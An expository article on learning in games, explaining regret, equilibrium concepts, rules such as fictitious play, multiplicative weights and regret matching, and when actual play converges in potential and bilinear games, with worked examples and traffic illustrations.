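# When Learning Converges in Actual Play: Potential Games and Bilinear Games

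## Games, Nash equilibrium and learning rules

The theory of learning in games studies players who meet repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to what the others have done. Its central question is whether this leads to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The classical results are about average strategies. When two players in a zero-sum game both follow a sensible learning rule, the averages of their past strategies approach an equilibrium, but their current strategies may cycle forever.

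Whether convergence of the average is good enough depends on what the strategies are for. A commuter takes one route this morning, not the average of last year's routes. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the current strategies reflect the decisions learners actually make. Poker programs find their strategies by self-play, and where theory covers only the average, the program must store a second copy of its whole strategy table, as Li and Huang (2026) explain in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, and engineers want the training to settle down. In *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022)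 cite the notorious difficulty of this training as one reason to look past averages, which they say provide no insight about the system's final state.

### One small game

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. For example, two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B. Both want to match, and they prefer matching on A.

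| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who picks one action for certain uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one per action. If Row plays A with probability p and Column plays A with probability q, independently, each has an expected payoff of

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The game has three Nash equilibria. Two are pure, (A, A) and (B, B), and both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. In the third, both players choose A with probability 1/3. When Column plays A with probability q = 1/3, Row earns 2/3 from either action and so cannot gain by deviating, and the same holds for Column. Each player earns less in this equilibrium (2/3) than in the pure ones (1 or 2). Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium, but every finite game has at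 least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Learning rules often approach an equilibrium without reaching it, so the theory also needs a measure of closeness. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than epsilon by changing strategy alone. If both players choose A with probability 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 1.63. Switching to A for certain would raise a player's payoff to 1.80, a gain of 0.17, so this is a 0.17-Nash equilibrium.

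### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Let xₜ be a player's mixed strategy in round t, and let uₜ be that player's payoff vector, whose entry uₜ(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the strategies the others use in round t. In the coordination game, Row's payoff vector is (2q, 1 − q). A player's expected payoff in round t is xₜ·uₜ, the sum over actions of probability times payoff.

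Regret compares what a player earned over T rounds with what the best single action would have earned, against the same behaviour by everyone else:

Reg(T) = maxₐ [u₁(a) + … + u_T(a)] − [x₁·u₁ + … + x_T·u_T].

A learning rule is no-regret if Reg(T) grows more slowly than T whatever the other players do, so that regret per round tends to zero or below. The slowest growth a rule can guarantee against adversarial play is of order √T.

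Players can have no regret even if their play never settles down. Suppose the players of the coordination game repeat a cycle of five rounds: (A, A), (B, B), (B, B), (A, B), (B, A). Each earns 4 per cycle. Always playing A would also have earned 4, and always playing B would have earned 3. Both players therefore have zero regret at the end of every cycle, though they fail to coordinate in two of the five rounds.

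The cycle does produce a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player, choosing before the draw, would rather commit to a fixed action than follow the draw. The frequencies in the cycle (1/5 on (A, A), 2/5 on (B, B), 1/5 on each mismatch) meet this condition. They aren't a Nash equilibrium, because that requires the players to randomise independently. If each player still played A with probability 2/5 but drew independently, A would earn 0.8 and B 0.6, so both players would want to play A more often.

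When every player follows a no-regret rule, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If regret grows like √T, getting within epsilon of this set takes on the order of 1/epsilon² rounds. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) arranges the equilibrium concepts as nested sets, with pure Nash equilibria innermost, mixed Nash equilibria around them and coarse correlated equilibria outermost. Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to learn, but Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, even with two players, so no simple rule can be expected to find them quickly in every game.

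### The learning rules

Each rule below computes a player's next strategy from payoff vectors. In the formulas, argmax stands for the strategy x that makes the expression after it largest, and the step size η (eta) sets how far the player moves in response to payoffs. Players may update all at once or take turns, which changes the payoff vector each player sees but not the formulas.

Best response ignores everything but the latest payoffs. The player does what would have been best against what the others just did:

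xₜ₊₁ = argmax x·uₜ.

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, applies the same idea to the whole past. With two players, it amounts to a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions:

xₜ₊₁ = argmax x·(u₁ + … + uₜ).

Projected gradient ascent takes a small step towards the actions that are doing well. The step may lead outside the set of valid probabilities, so the rule then moves to the nearest valid point, an operation written Π:

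xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η uₜ).

If both players in the coordination game start by playing A with probability 0.5, Row's payoff vector is (1, 0.5), and a step size of 0.1 raises Row's probability of A to 0.525.

Mirror descent generalises this. The player goes after the current payoffs but pays a price for moving far from the current strategy:

xₜ₊₁ = argmax { η x·uₜ − D(x, xₜ) }.

Here D is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance defined from a convex function R by D(x, y) = R(x) − R(y) − ∇R(y)·(x − y). If R(x) is half the squared length of x, D(x, y) is half the squared ordinary distance between x and y, and mirror descent becomes projected gradient ascent. The word "descent" comes from problems of minimising a function. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018) notes that some writers also use "mirror descent" for follow the regularized leader, a different family described below.

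Multiplicative weights is mirror descent with R equal to negative entropy, the sum of x(a) log x(a). The player multiplies each action's probability by a factor that rises with its payoff, then rescales:

xₜ₊₁(a) = xₜ(a) e^(η uₜ(a)) / Σ_b xₜ(b) e^(η uₜ(b)).

From the same starting point and with the same step size, Row's probability of A goes to about 0.5125. Under this rule, a probability that starts positive never reaches zero, whereas projected gradient ascent can reduce an action's probability to zero.

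Follow the regularized leader (FTRL) is fictitious play with a brake. The player responds to the sum of all past payoffs, minus a penalty R that keeps the strategy mixed:

xₜ₊₁ = argmax { x·(u₁ + … + uₜ) − R(x)/η }.

As the step size η grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the rule becomes fictitious play. The penalty gives the rule its no-regret property, which fictitious play lacks. With a constant step size, regret is at most a constant divided by η plus a constant times ηT, so a player who knows T can choose η in proportion to 1/√T and keep regret at order √T.

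Regret matching has no step size. The player keeps a running score for each action, recording how much better that action would have done than the strategies actually used, and plays actions in proportion to their positive scores:

rₜ(a) = rₜ₋₁(a) + uₜ(a) − xₜ·uₜ,

xₜ₊₁(a) = max(rₜ(a), 0) / Σ_b max(rₜ(b), 0).

If no score is positive, the player repeats the previous strategy. A variant called regret matching plus resets negative scores to zero after every round. The lack of a step size is a large part of the appeal in poker because, as Li and Huang point out, stakes differ so much between parts of the game that a single step size doesn't work for all of them. Their solvers place one such learner at every decision point. Regret matching can also change strategies abruptly. In the example above, Row goes from playing A with probability one half to playing it with certainty after a single round.

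### Current strategy or whole history

Some learning rules adjust the current strategy, while others sum the entire history and compute a new strategy from the total. This difference is easy to miss in the formulas, but much of what follows depends on it.

Suppose Column plays A for 100 rounds and then B forever. Row first plays A and B with probability one half each, then updates its strategy using a learning rule. Row's payoff vector is (2, 0) for the first 100 rounds and (0, 1) after that. How many rounds of B must Column play before Row's next strategy gives B a probability of at least one half?

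| Row's rule | Rounds of B needed |
|---|---|
| Best response | 1 |
| Regret matching plus | 1 |
| Projected gradient ascent, step size 0.1 | 10 |
| Fictitious play | 200 (a tie; B is the clear choice one round later) |
| Multiplicative weights, any constant step size | 200 |
| FTRL with the squared-length penalty, any constant step size | 200 |
| Regret matching | 200 |

The 200s arise because A leads by 200 in total payoff after 100 rounds and B makes up only 1 per round. Multiplicative weights belongs in this group even though its formula starts from xₜ, because the current probabilities encode the whole past. With a step size of 0.1, Row's probability of B has fallen to about two in a billion by round 100, and it takes as many rounds to recover as a running total would. Mirror descent and FTRL are the same rule for the penalty that gives multiplicative weights, and more generally when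 the slope of R becomes infinite at the edge of the strategy set.

The squared-length penalty has no such slope, and with it projected gradient ascent and FTRL can differ, as Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. From a uniform start, the two give identical play as long as the strategy stays strictly between 0 and 1. Once Row plays A with probability 1, projected gradient ascent discards any further push toward A, while FTRL keeps adding it to the total. Regret matching and regret matching plus differ in the same way, since earlier work had matched the first to FTRL and the second to gradient steps.

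A player with a long memory can barely change strategy between rounds while still being far from a best response. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, give the example of an action whose payoff is 1 for t rounds and then drops to 0, while another action's payoff is now 1. FTRL then changes the strategy by an amount of order 1/t, which is tiny for large t, even though the strategy is now about as bad as it could be. A small change from one round to the next is therefore reasonable evidence of equilibrium under gradient steps but poor evidence under FTRL.

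### Potential games and bilinear games

A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly the deviator's gain whenever one player deviates, so a player who improves their own payoff also raises the potential. The standard example is traffic. Roughgarden describes routing games in which each player picks a path through a network and the delay on each road depends on how many players use it. Suppose the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it, and a road with n cars has the score 1 + 2 + … + n. If a driver leaves a road with five cars for a road with three, the driver's delay falls from 5 to 4. The first road's score loses 5 and the second road's score gains 4, so the total score also falls by 1. (Drivers want low delay, so the potential for payoffs is minus this total.) The same argument works for any rule linking delay to the number of cars. Robert Rosenthal,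 an economist, showed this in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later showed that every potential game is equivalent to a congestion game of this type. The coordination game is also a potential game. It is a common-interest game, in which the shared payoff is itself the potential.

In a bilinear game, two players choose vectors x and y, and their payoffs are x'Ay and x'By, where A and B are fixed matrices and x' is x written as a row. Each payoff is linear in the player's own vector when the other's stays fixed. In the version with continuous actions, x and y can be any vectors. A linear payoff on an unbounded set has no maximum unless it is constant, so at an equilibrium each player's payoff must be constant in their own action. In the smallest case, where each player chooses one number and the payoffs are xy and −xy, this happens only at x = y = 0. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of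 Gradient-Based Methods for a Whole Spectrum* (2019) treats bilinear games as models of the convergence problems in GAN training. The plain gradient method fails to converge on them, but the optimistic gradient method, which modifies the step, does better.

A two-player finite game is also bilinear when the players use mixed strategies. In the coordination game, the payoff matrices A and B are the same, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and x and y are probability vectors. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, play can reach a corner such as (A, A) and stay there, whereas an unbounded game has no corners. With three or more players, the payoff is a product of more than two strategies, so the game is no longer bilinear.

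"Smooth game" has two meanings that are regularly confused. It often means a game whose payoffs are differentiable functions of the players' choices, and the convergence results that follow use it in this sense. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), for instance, works with "differentiable games", whose losses have continuous second derivatives. Roughgarden's smooth games instead satisfy a condition on total cost, which limits how wasteful an equilibrium can be and involves no derivatives. For any two outcomes s and z, the costs that players would each incur by switching alone from s to their part in z must sum to at most λ times the total cost of z plus μ times the total cost of s. At a Nash equilibrium s, nobody gains by such a switch, so the total cost of s obeys the same bound. If μ is below 1, rearranging shows that the total cost of s is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible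 total. For traffic whose delays rise linearly with the number of cars, the condition holds with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the total delay at equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

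## What it means for actual play to converge

A theorem that learners "converge to Nash equilibrium" may be about any of four things. Time-average frequencies are how often each player has chosen each action so far. Beliefs are what a player expects the others to do next. Strategies are the probabilities a player uses in the current round, and realised actions are the actions drawn from those probabilities. One of these can settle while another never does, even in a game with two actions.

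### Two players who never match

Row and Column each choose A or B. Each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The game has two pure equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), and a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses A with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/2.

Both players use fictitious play, but they start with opposite beliefs. Row gives weight 1 to Column choosing A and 0.5 to B, as if Row had already seen Column play A once and B half a time. Column gives weight 0.5 to Row choosing A and 1 to B. In each round, both players choose the action with the larger weight, then add 1 to the weight of the action the other just played.

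| Round | Row's weights on Column's A, B | Column's weights on Row's A, B | Play | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | (A, B) | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 1 | (B, A) | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1.5 | 1.5, 2 | (A, B) | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2.5 | 2.5, 2 | (B, A) | 0 |

A player's two weights always differ by exactly 0.5, so there is never a tie and the pattern repeats forever. Row's belief that Column will choose A goes 0.67, 0.40, 0.57, 0.44 and approaches 0.5, as does each player's frequency of A. Beliefs and frequencies therefore both converge to the mixed equilibrium, which has an expected payoff of 1/2, but the players earn 0 in every round. Tossing a coin would have guaranteed each of them 1/2 on average. Always choosing A would also have earned each of them about 1/2 per round, so regret after T rounds is about T/2, whereas no-regret rules require regret to grow more slowly than T.

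Only each player's separate frequencies converge to the equilibrium. The players spend half their rounds at (A, B) and half at (B, A), whereas independent coin tosses would put them in each of the four cells a quarter of the time. The joint frequencies aren't even a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Kreps made this objection in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (1992 working paper, published in 1993), using a battle of the sexes, a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. One way of coordinating pays them 2 and 1, the other pays 1 and 2, and failing to coordinate pays both 0. With suitable starting weights, the frequencies approach the 2/3 and 1/3 of the mixed equilibrium, but the players fail to coordinate in every round. Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, credit the objection to Fudenberg and Kreps and to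 Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*. They state it in terms of payoffs, saying that a fictitious player may earn less on average than they could have guaranteed.

One defence is that a mixed equilibrium describes beliefs, and the beliefs do converge. Fudenberg and Kreps replied that players would hardly overlook such a striking pattern. They also added a third player, who watches the other two and does best with one action if the pair fail to coordinate at least two thirds of the time, and with another otherwise. The pair always fail. But if the third player tallies their frequencies separately and assumes independence, the estimated chance of failure is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, which is below two thirds, so the third player picks the wrong action. With three or more players, then, it matters whether beliefs follow joint or separate frequencies.

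For fictitious play with two actions each, the example is largely an exception. Sela and Herreiner proved that in almost every such coordination game, fictitious players who break ties at random coordinate from some round on with probability one. If the players always mismatch, Row plays A exactly when Column plays B, so those two actions have equal frequencies. The frequencies must also converge to the mixed equilibrium, so that equilibrium must give Row's A and Column's B the same probability. The matching game meets this condition (1/2 and 1/2). The earlier coordination game, with payoffs of 2 and 1, does not (1/3 and 2/3), so its players eventually match. They then keep matching, because fictitious play never leaves a strict equilibrium.

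Outside that setting, the problem is more robust to changes in the payoffs. In any two-action coordination game, players who best-respond only to the last round will alternate between (A, B) and (B, A) forever once they have mismatched. With a memory of two rounds, Sela and Herreiner's construction gives the repeating sequence (A, B), (A, B), (B, A) whenever Row prefers to match on A and Column prefers to match on B, and this cycle survives small changes in the payoffs. Fudenberg and Kreps note that in rock-paper-scissors, fictitious players usually end up avoiding the three tied cells and spending a sixth of the time in each of the others, whereas independent play would spend a ninth of the time in every cell. They conjectured that the same happens in all games with nearby payoffs.

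Even the separate frequencies need not settle. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) gives an example in which two groups of academics announce positions on three doctrines, each with two variants. Once the groups choose different variants of one doctrine, fictitious play moves both to the next doctrine, where they again choose different variants. The squabbles over successive doctrines last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, each about five times as long as the one before. By the time a squabble ends, it makes up roughly four fifths of the whole history, so the frequencies keep swinging and never come near an equilibrium. This cannot happen in a potential game, where Monderer and Shapley proved that the frequencies of fictitious play always approach equilibrium.

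### Beliefs, strategies and actions

Under fictitious play with two players, beliefs and frequencies have the same limit because the starting weights fade. Other ways of forming beliefs don't guarantee this. In the matching game, a player who expects the opponent to repeat the last action has beliefs that flip every round, although the frequencies converge. Fudenberg and Kreps give another example using matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Their players give equal probability to every action the opponent has used at least a tenth of the time. Each player is then always indifferent, and both break the tie by repeatedly playing tails, tails, heads. Their beliefs are exactly at the equilibrium in every round, but their frequencies converge to 2/3 tails and 1/3 heads, which is not an equilibrium.

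Strategies can converge even when actions do not. Fudenberg and Kreps give the example of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. Suppose that each player cooperates with probability 1/t in round t. The strategies converge to certain defection. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so if the draws are independent, each player will, with probability one, cooperate infinitely often. If the probability were 1/t² instead, each would cooperate only finitely often. When strategies converge to a mixed equilibrium, realised actions keep varying because the equilibrium itself requires randomising. By the law of large numbers, convergent strategies do imply that the frequencies of realised actions converge to the same limit. The converse is false, as the two fictitious players above show.

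*From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) distinguishes weak learning from strong learning. In weak learning, the distance from the players' empirical frequencies, or from some fixed function of them, to the set of Nash equilibria tends to zero. In strong learning, the distance from the strategies the players are using to that set tends to zero. Players who learn only weakly may never play an equilibrium. This is a particular risk in fictitious play because its players almost always use pure strategies (Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie, *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets*, 2014), which cannot approach the equilibrium if the only one is mixed.

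Swenson and colleagues also showed how to turn weak learning into strong learning. In round t, a player makes a deliberate best response, as in fictitious play, with probability ρ(t). Otherwise the player draws an action at random from their own past frequencies, which count only deliberate best responses. The probability ρ(t) must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that deliberate responses never stop. The players' counts of deliberate responses must also stay in proportion. Setting ρ(t) = 1/t^r with r between 0 and 1 meets both conditions. The deliberate rounds then form something close to ordinary fictitious play, so the frequencies approach equilibrium. Since ρ(t) goes to zero, the current strategies approach the frequencies, and therefore equilibrium too.

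This gives strong learning in two-player zero-sum games, in potential games and in almost all two-player games where one player has just two actions. If play in the matching game approaches the mixed equilibrium, the players now draw their actions independently and earn about 1/2 instead of 0. But the method requires opponents to know which moves were deliberate, for instance from a tag attached to each move, and it slows learning. With ρ(t) = t^(−0.35), which Swenson and colleagues used in a simulation of matching pennies, only about 136 of the first 1,000 rounds would count.

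### Last iterate, best iterate, point and set

Strong learning is last-iterate convergence to the set of Nash equilibria, so the current strategies approach the set but may not approach any particular equilibrium in it. Convergence to a single point is stricter. A best-iterate guarantee is weaker than both because it requires only that the distance to equilibrium in the closest round so far shrink toward zero. Four ways of playing the matching game illustrate the differences.

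| Play | Current strategies approach one equilibrium | Current strategies approach the set | Best iterate approaches the set | Time averages approach the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) in every round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (A, A), (A, A), (B, B), repeated | no | yes | yes | no |
| (A, A) in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise (A, B) | no | no | yes | no |
| (A, B), (B, A), repeated | no | no | no | yes |

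Convergence to a point implies every property to its right, because the average of a convergent sequence has the same limit. Convergence to the set implies best-iterate convergence. These are the only implications between the columns. In the second row, play is at an equilibrium in every round, yet each player's average strategy gives A probability 2/3. The only best response to that average is to choose A for certain, so the averages are not an equilibrium. *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, by Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, states that convergence of actual play implies convergence of the averages, which requires convergence to a point.

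Play that converges to the set of equilibria often converges to a single equilibrium. If a game has finitely many equilibria and the players' strategies change by less and less each round, play that approaches the set cannot keep jumping between distant equilibria, so it must settle on one. This argument fails if the equilibria form a continuum. For example, a player whose two actions always give the same payoff can drift between them indefinitely without leaving the set.

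Convergence proofs for potential games naturally lead to best-iterate bounds. Suppose a learning rule raises the potential in each round by at least c times the square of the largest gain any player could get by deviating, and the potential can rise by at most D in total. The squared gains then sum to at most D/c. In any T rounds, at least one therefore has a largest gain of √(D/(cT)) or less, so it takes at most about D/(cε²) rounds to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. In 2022 Anagnostides and colleagues proved a bound of this order for a family of mirror-descent rules in potential games.

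The argument doesn't identify the good round, and a later one may be worse. It also shows that the gains from deviating tend to zero, since infinitely many terms with a finite sum must do so. Play in a finite game therefore approaches the set of equilibria, but the bound on the rate applies only to the best iterate. This hardly matters to someone computing an equilibrium, since the program can check each profile and stop at a good one. Independent players, however, don't know when to stop, because each can see their own gain from deviating but not the others'.

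Guarantees about most rounds fall between these two. Cohen and colleagues recount a result by Robert Kleinberg and others about learners in certain potential games. With probability close to 1, after a fairly short initial period, the learners spend a fraction of the time as close to 1 as desired at a pure equilibrium. This is much stronger than a guarantee of one good round, but it still allows occasional departures forever.

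### If no-regret players settle down, they settle at a Nash equilibrium

Low regret and convergence of current strategies are separate properties. In 2022 Anagnostides and colleagues pointed out that if every player uses a no-regret rule and everyone's strategies converge, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium. The players randomise independently in each round, so the joint distribution of play is the product of their strategies. If the strategies converge to a profile x*, the average of these joint distributions converges to the product distribution given by x*. Because the players have no regret, this average must also approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so the product distribution is itself a coarse correlated equilibrium. No player can therefore gain by switching to a fixed action while the others play their strategies in x*, so x* is a Nash equilibrium.

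The regret formula gives the same conclusion in one line. If all strategies converge, so does a player's payoff vector, to some u*, and

Reg(T)/T → maxₐ u*(a) − x*·u*,

where x* now stands for that player's own limit strategy. The right-hand side is the gain from switching to the best action at the limit. A no-regret rule forces it to be zero.

Without the no-regret property, strategies can converge to nearly anything. Suppose two players use multiplicative weights in the coordination game that pays 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. Both start at probability 1/2, and the step size in round t is 1/t². The steps add up to less than 1.65, which limits how far the strategies can move. Each player's probability of A rises towards a limit of about 0.76, where either could gain about 0.3 by switching to A for certain. Fictitious play isn't a no-regret rule either, but Fudenberg and Kreps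 prove a similar result for it and related rules. If players' beliefs approach the observed joint frequencies and their choices come ever closer to maximising their immediate payoff, they have probability zero of staying for ever within a small neighbourhood of a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Because Nash equilibria are hard to compute, no efficient no-regret rule can have strategies that converge quickly in every game. Some no-regret rules fail to converge even in games whose equilibria are easy to compute. For example, multiplicative weights can cycle in zero-sum games.

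### Low regret alone is not enough

Low regret guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria, which can be very poor predictions. Cohen and colleagues cite a four-action variant of rock-paper-scissors, due to Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk, with a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players use only strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better whatever the opponent does.

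*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a learner has zero regret but never settles. A single learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 to maximise a function. It cycles through 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, where the function's slopes are 2, −1, −2 and 1. A polynomial of degree four has exactly these slopes. Regret is computed by treating the slope as the payoff per unit of x. The slopes sum to zero, so any fixed x would have earned nothing over the cycle. The learner earned 0.6·2 − 0.7·1 − 0.4·2 + 0.3·1, which is also zero, so its regret is zero at the end of every cycle. Yet the slope is at least 1 in absolute value at all four points, so none of them is close to being a point where it would make sense to stop.

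That example isn't a game, and gradient ascent would not produce the cycle. But the same trick works in the matching game with the following strategies.

| Round | Row's probability of A | Column's probability of A | Payoff to each | Gain from the best deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

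Each player earns 2 over the cycle and would also have earned 2 by always playing A or always playing B, so regret is zero. The joint distribution, averaged over the four rounds, puts 1/4 on each cell. This average is the mixed Nash equilibrium, unlike in the fictitious-play example, where correlation between the players' actions prevented that. Even so, the players' strategies in any single round are not an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε < 1/8.

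A no-regret learning rule can include such a script. A player follows the script for as long as the other does, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret rule at the first departure. Regret during the script never exceeds a small constant, so the combined rule is no-regret against any opponent. Two players who use it will cycle forever in one of the simplest potential games. A proof that actual play converges must therefore use some property of the learning rule beyond its no-regret guarantee.

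The difference comes from the shape of the objective. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues show that if a single learner maximises a concave function, which has no separate peaks or valleys, the average value over T rounds is within Reg(T)/T of the maximum. Low regret therefore brings the learner near the top in most rounds. The potential of the matching game, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), has peaks at (A, A) and (B, B) with a dip between them, and players can circle the dip with no regret. Ordinary learning rules can show a similar gap between average and actual play. In some two-player common-interest games, regret matching quickly brings average play close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, but its current strategies take exponentially long to come near a Nash equilibrium.

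## Potential games when players move one at a time

The simplest proof that actual play settles is for finite potential games in which players take turns, and it does not involve regret. If each player moves only to an action that raises their own payoff, play stops after finitely many moves, and it can only stop at a pure Nash equilibrium.

### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

A potential P gives a number to every profile of pure actions. When player i changes action and the other players keep theirs, let Δuᵢ be the change in player i's payoff and ΔP the change in the potential. There are four common kinds of potential.

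| Kind | Condition on every solo move |
|---|---|
| Exact | Δuᵢ = ΔP |
| Weighted | Δuᵢ = wᵢ ΔP, where each player i has a fixed positive weight wᵢ |
| Ordinal | Δuᵢ and ΔP have the same sign |
| Generalised ordinal | if Δuᵢ is positive, so is ΔP |

Each condition implies the ones below it, and "potential game" alone means one with an exact potential. In traffic, if payoffs are in money and drivers value a minute differently, an exact potential measured in minutes becomes a weighted one. If one driver's cost is instead the square of the delay, cutting the delay from 5 to 4 saves that driver 9, and cutting it from 7 to 4 saves 33. The second cut is three times as large but saves more than three times as much, so no fixed weight fits both. The driver's cost and the potential still change in the same direction, so the potential is ordinal.

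Even an exact potential doesn't require shared interests. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Switching from cooperation to defection always raises a player's payoff by 1, whatever the other player does. It also raises the number of defectors by 1, so that number is an exact potential. Yet the players' payoffs have a correlation of −0.6 across the four outcomes.

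Ordinal potentials can be fragile. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives this example, in which θ is a tiny positive number.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Players who take turns improving their payoffs end at (B, B). Replacing θ with −θ makes Row prefer A when Column plays B, and play then cycles through (A, A), (B, A), (B, B), (A, B) forever. The original game has an ordinal potential but no exact one. Under an exact potential, the movers' gains and losses around any closed loop of solo moves must sum to zero, because the potential returns to its starting value. In the original game, they sum to 1 + 2 − θ + 1 around this loop, or nearly 4.

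### Rosenthal's potential

Three drivers each choose a highway or a side street. With one, two or three cars, the delay is 1, 4 or 7 minutes respectively on the highway and 4, 5 or 6 minutes on the side street. Rosenthal's potential is the sum, over both roads, of the delays with one car, two cars and so on up to the number of cars currently on that road. With two cars on the highway and one on the side street, the potential is (1 + 4) + 4 = 9.

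| Cars on highway, side street | Rosenthal's potential | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 12 | 21 |
| 2, 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 1, 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 0, 3 | 15 | 18 |

This potential counts delay, so it falls when a driver makes a move that shortens their own delay. When all three are on the highway, a driver who leaves cuts their delay from 7 minutes to 4, and the potential falls from 12 to 9. When two are on the side street, one of them can switch to the highway and cut their delay from 5 minutes to 4, and the potential falls from 10 to 9. With two on the highway and one on the side street, no driver can shorten their delay by switching. Drivers who minimise their own delays therefore end up with a total delay one minute higher than if only one car took the highway.

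To see why this works in any network, suppose the drivers join one at a time, each adding to the total the delay they meet on joining. The last to join adds exactly the delay they experience. The order doesn't affect the total, so any driver can count as the last. When a driver changes route, the total therefore changes by the difference between that driver's new and old delays.

The coordination game that gives each player 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B illustrates the idea behind Monderer and Shapley's converse, that every potential game is equivalent to a congestion game. The equivalent congestion game has four resources, one for each cell, and an action uses every resource whose cell includes it. Row's A therefore uses AA and AB, and Column's A uses AA and BA. AA gives each player 2 when both use it, BB gives each player 1 when both use it, and the resources otherwise give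 nothing. Each player then gets the same payoffs as in the original game. If a payoff also has a part that depends only on the other players' actions, extra resources can reproduce it.

### The finite improvement property

When players maximize payoffs rather than minimize delays, each profitable move by a single player raises the potential. Play therefore never returns to an earlier profile, and since there are finitely many profiles, it must stop. It stops only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by moving alone. The guarantee that play stops is called the finite improvement property, and it proves that every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium. Players don't have to choose the best available action, follow a fixed order or know each other's payoffs.

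A generalised ordinal potential is enough to guarantee that improving moves end, because only the direction of change matters. Monderer and Shapley showed that it is also necessary, and *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short proof. If every sequence of improving moves ends, let P(s) be minus the length of the longest such sequence from profile s. When a player improves by moving from s to t, the longest sequence from t is at least one step shorter than the longest from s, so P(t) is greater than P(s). In the three-driver game, this potential is 0 at the equilibrium, −1 when one or three cars are on the highway, and −2 when none are.

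The proof has four premises:

- Each player has finitely many actions. A player whose payoff is simply the number they choose between 0 and 1 can go to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, improving every time and never stopping.
- Players move one at a time.
- Whoever moves knows correctly which action pays more. A driver who misjudges a delay can undo earlier progress, and in log-linear learning players choose worse actions on purpose with small probability, so play never stops for good.
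- Anyone who could gain eventually gets a turn.

### Two drivers who swap roads forever

Two drivers choose between two identical roads, where the delay in minutes equals the number of cars. Both start on road 1 and wait 2 minutes. Each sees that road 2 would take 1 minute, so both switch, and both wait 2 minutes again. If they always best-respond to the last round, they switch together forever.

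Rosenthal's potential is 1 + 2 = 3 when the drivers share a road and 1 + 1 = 2 when they don't. Either driver would lower it from 3 to 2 by moving alone, but when both move, it stays at 3. Each driver's forecast would have been correct if the other had stayed put.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) studied how often this happens in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*. They drew the potential of each profile independently from a continuous distribution and had all players best-respond at once. They proved that two players with enough actions each almost always fall into a cycle of length two. For any ε, the probability of reaching such a cycle within log ε / log(3/4) rounds is at least 1 − ε once the number of actions is large enough. For ε = 0.05, that is about ten rounds, and the bound doesn't grow as more actions are added.

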